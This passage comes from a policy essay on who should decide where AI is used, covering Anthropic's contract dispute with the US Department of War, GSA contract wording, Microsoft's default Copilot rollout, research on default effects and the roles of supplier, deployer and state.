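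Anthropic had different reasons for its two exclusions. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because it did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the department ran operations.

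It is reasonable for a developer to exclude uses for which its model isn't reliable enough, just as a manufacturer can rate a crane for ten tonnes without trying to control the building site. But the developer should also specify a test that would lift the exclusion, because a later model may be reliable enough. Without such a test, customers can't tell whether the exclusion reflects the model's limits or the developer's opinion of their work.

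Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on legal grounds, arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, if an agency may lawfully buy phone location records, analysts reading them without AI could follow only a few people, but a model could combine the records of millions and pick out everyone who had visited a particular clinic or church, without any change in the law.

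Anthropic may see sooner than legislators what a model makes possible, but that knowledge gives it no special authority on how much surveillance a country should allow. Still, a company's refusal to help does not set the law for everyone else. The department could go to another supplier, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other model-makers had accepted the department's terms.

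The strength of both positions therefore depends on how many suppliers there are. If one of five refuses, the government loses little, and the refusal is mostly a matter of that company's conscience. If all five refused, or if only one had a good enough model, private companies would hold something like a veto. The government's power to punish matters too, because a right to decline is worth little if a company can lose its other customers for using it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the D.C. Circuit had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

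### An argument about exclusions

Anthropic and the department both accepted default access. The department's term, "all lawful uses", opens Claude to everything that legislators have not prohibited. Anthropic's version did the same but excluded two further uses. Neither side proposed requiring approval for each military task before Claude could be used for it, although the department's own Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons.

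As a result, the dispute did not cover most of the uses in between, such as recommending targets to an officer who has only seconds to consider each one. Both versions of the contract would probably allow this use without requiring anyone to show that Claude recommends targets well or that the officer has time to check them.

Lin's order also describes the exclusions as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce and no direct way to monitor. Even if Anthropic had won the negotiation, it would have had to rely on the department to police itself.

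### The civilian contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has moved closer to opt-in access. It had earlier stopped offering Anthropic's models to agencies, on the day of Trump's order. Its draft contract clause for AI in March 2026 would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the department's standard. A revised draft in June would limit use to the purposes stated in the contract.

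The change would matter most when an agency finds a new use for an AI system it already has. Suppose an agency buys an assistant to summarise letters from benefit claimants, and a manager later wants it to flag claims that might be fraudulent. Under the March wording, the licence already covers this. Under the June wording, the agency has to change the contract first, so at least one official has to notice the new use and write it down. The supplier also has a chance to say that it never tested the product for detecting fraud.

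A contract clause is still a weaker check than a proper approval. The officials who write contracts know about prices and terms but may know little about how fraud investigators would use a list of flagged claims. The agency would still have to decide whether the use is high-impact under M-25-21. A contract that states its purpose as "supporting agency operations" would in practice bring back the March wording.

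### When the supplier switches a feature on

Most organisations never negotiate what their AI may do. They find that an update has added an AI feature to a product they already use. The supplier has then opened a domain to AI, or at least made it much easier for AI to enter, without the customer deciding to allow it.

In October 2024 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia and raised their prices. The Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued a year later, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them to pay the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also had a "Classic" plan, without Copilot and at the old price, but customers saw it only if they began to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to customers who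 switched to the Classic plan.

The Australian case shows how a supplier can make refusing AI harder than accepting it. Sales figures are a poor guide to demand here, because many people who paid for Copilot may never have known they could decline it. The case is about what Microsoft told its customers, so it does not establish that a supplier needs permission to add AI to a product.

In September 2025 Microsoft announced plans to automatically install its Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that already had its desktop office programs. Administrators could opt out, and Microsoft excluded the European Economic Area, so a different default was possible. Installing the app does not give staff access to all of Copilot's features, but an employer with an opt-in policy had to notice the announcement and opt out to keep the app off its computers.

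A missed setting can do more harm than an unwanted icon, as Mountain View found when Flock Safety opened its cameras to federal agencies.

### How strongly defaults steer people

Defaults can have very large effects on what people choose. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, examined an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Employees could opt out at any time. About 86% of them took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up. Many also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

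*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would choose an option without a default, an effect of that size would raise the share to about three-quarters. In some settings the effect was much smaller, and a few defaults had no effect or backfired. The studies predate today's AI products, so the average is only a rough guide to what happens when a supplier switches on an assistant by default.

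The reasons that defaults work seem to apply here. Keeping a default takes no effort, people get used to what they have, and they may take the default as advice from whoever set it. The last reason is especially awkward for opt-in access. An employee who sees an AI button in the company's email program could reasonably assume that the company has approved it, when nobody there may have known about it beforehand.

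If suppliers shipped every new AI function switched off, many people would never find the ones that would help them, such as automatic captions for someone who is hard of hearing. A workplace can have suppliers deliver new functions switched off for its accounts, then turn on the useful ones for everyone once it has approved them. That way, the employer chooses the defaults and employees still get useful functions without having to look for them. The contract should state explicitly that new functions arrive switched off, and somebody should check the settings after each major update.

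### Supplier, deployer and state

The supplier, the deployer and the state each know something the others don't, and each has reasons to decide badly.

| | Supplier | Deployer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Best, from building and testing it | Limited to its own tests and what the supplier discloses | Often second-hand, unless it runs its own tests |
| Knowledge of the setting | Poor, and it may not see how customers use the product | Best, especially among staff who do the work | Broad, but seldom detailed |
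| Incentives | Wants sales, but also fears lawsuits and scandal | Gets the savings, while others may bear much of the harm | Should protect the public, but may want quick results or more power |
| Legitimacy | May decline to sell, but nobody elected it | Answers for its own staff and services | Can make rules for everyone, subject to courts and elections |

The supplier of an AI system is best placed to say what the system can't do. It should publish this with the evidence, so that customers can tell a tested weakness from a precaution or a moral objection. But it is in a poor position to approve particular uses, because it has no first-hand knowledge of the hospital ward or police station where people will rely on the answers.

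The deployer should therefore make most decisions about whether to open a domain. It can test the system on its own records and watch what staff do with the output. Its main weakness is that it may ignore harm to other people, as the hospital in the earlier calculation did when patients suffered most of the harm from medication errors.

The state can correct for this by requiring approval where the harm falls mostly on people who usually have no say, such as patients and criminal suspects. But it would be a poor judge of thousands of ordinary uses. State bodies also sometimes disagree with each other, as Utah's AI office and its medical licensing board did.

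These roles are harder to separate when the deployer is part of the state. The Department of War was Anthropic's customer, decided for itself which military uses were wise, and could penalise the company for refusing its terms. A private hospital that disliked a supplier's terms could only buy a different product.

Fortune (2026) reports that government lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not properly evaluate them. That gives the department reason to worry about a supplier it distrusts. For the same reason, it should listen when the maker says that its model isn't fit for a task, and keep any model out of that task until somebody can test it there.

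It would be better for Congress to settle the disputed uses than to leave them to contract negotiations. A law on mass surveillance with AI would have more legitimacy than a company's terms of service or a secretary's memo. It would apply to every supplier, so the department could not avoid the limit by switching suppliers, and a company could not impose a limit that legislators had considered and rejected. Autonomous weapons also need a technical judgement. Congress could require evidence that a model is reliable before the department uses it in such a weapon, and have someone outside the department check that evidence.
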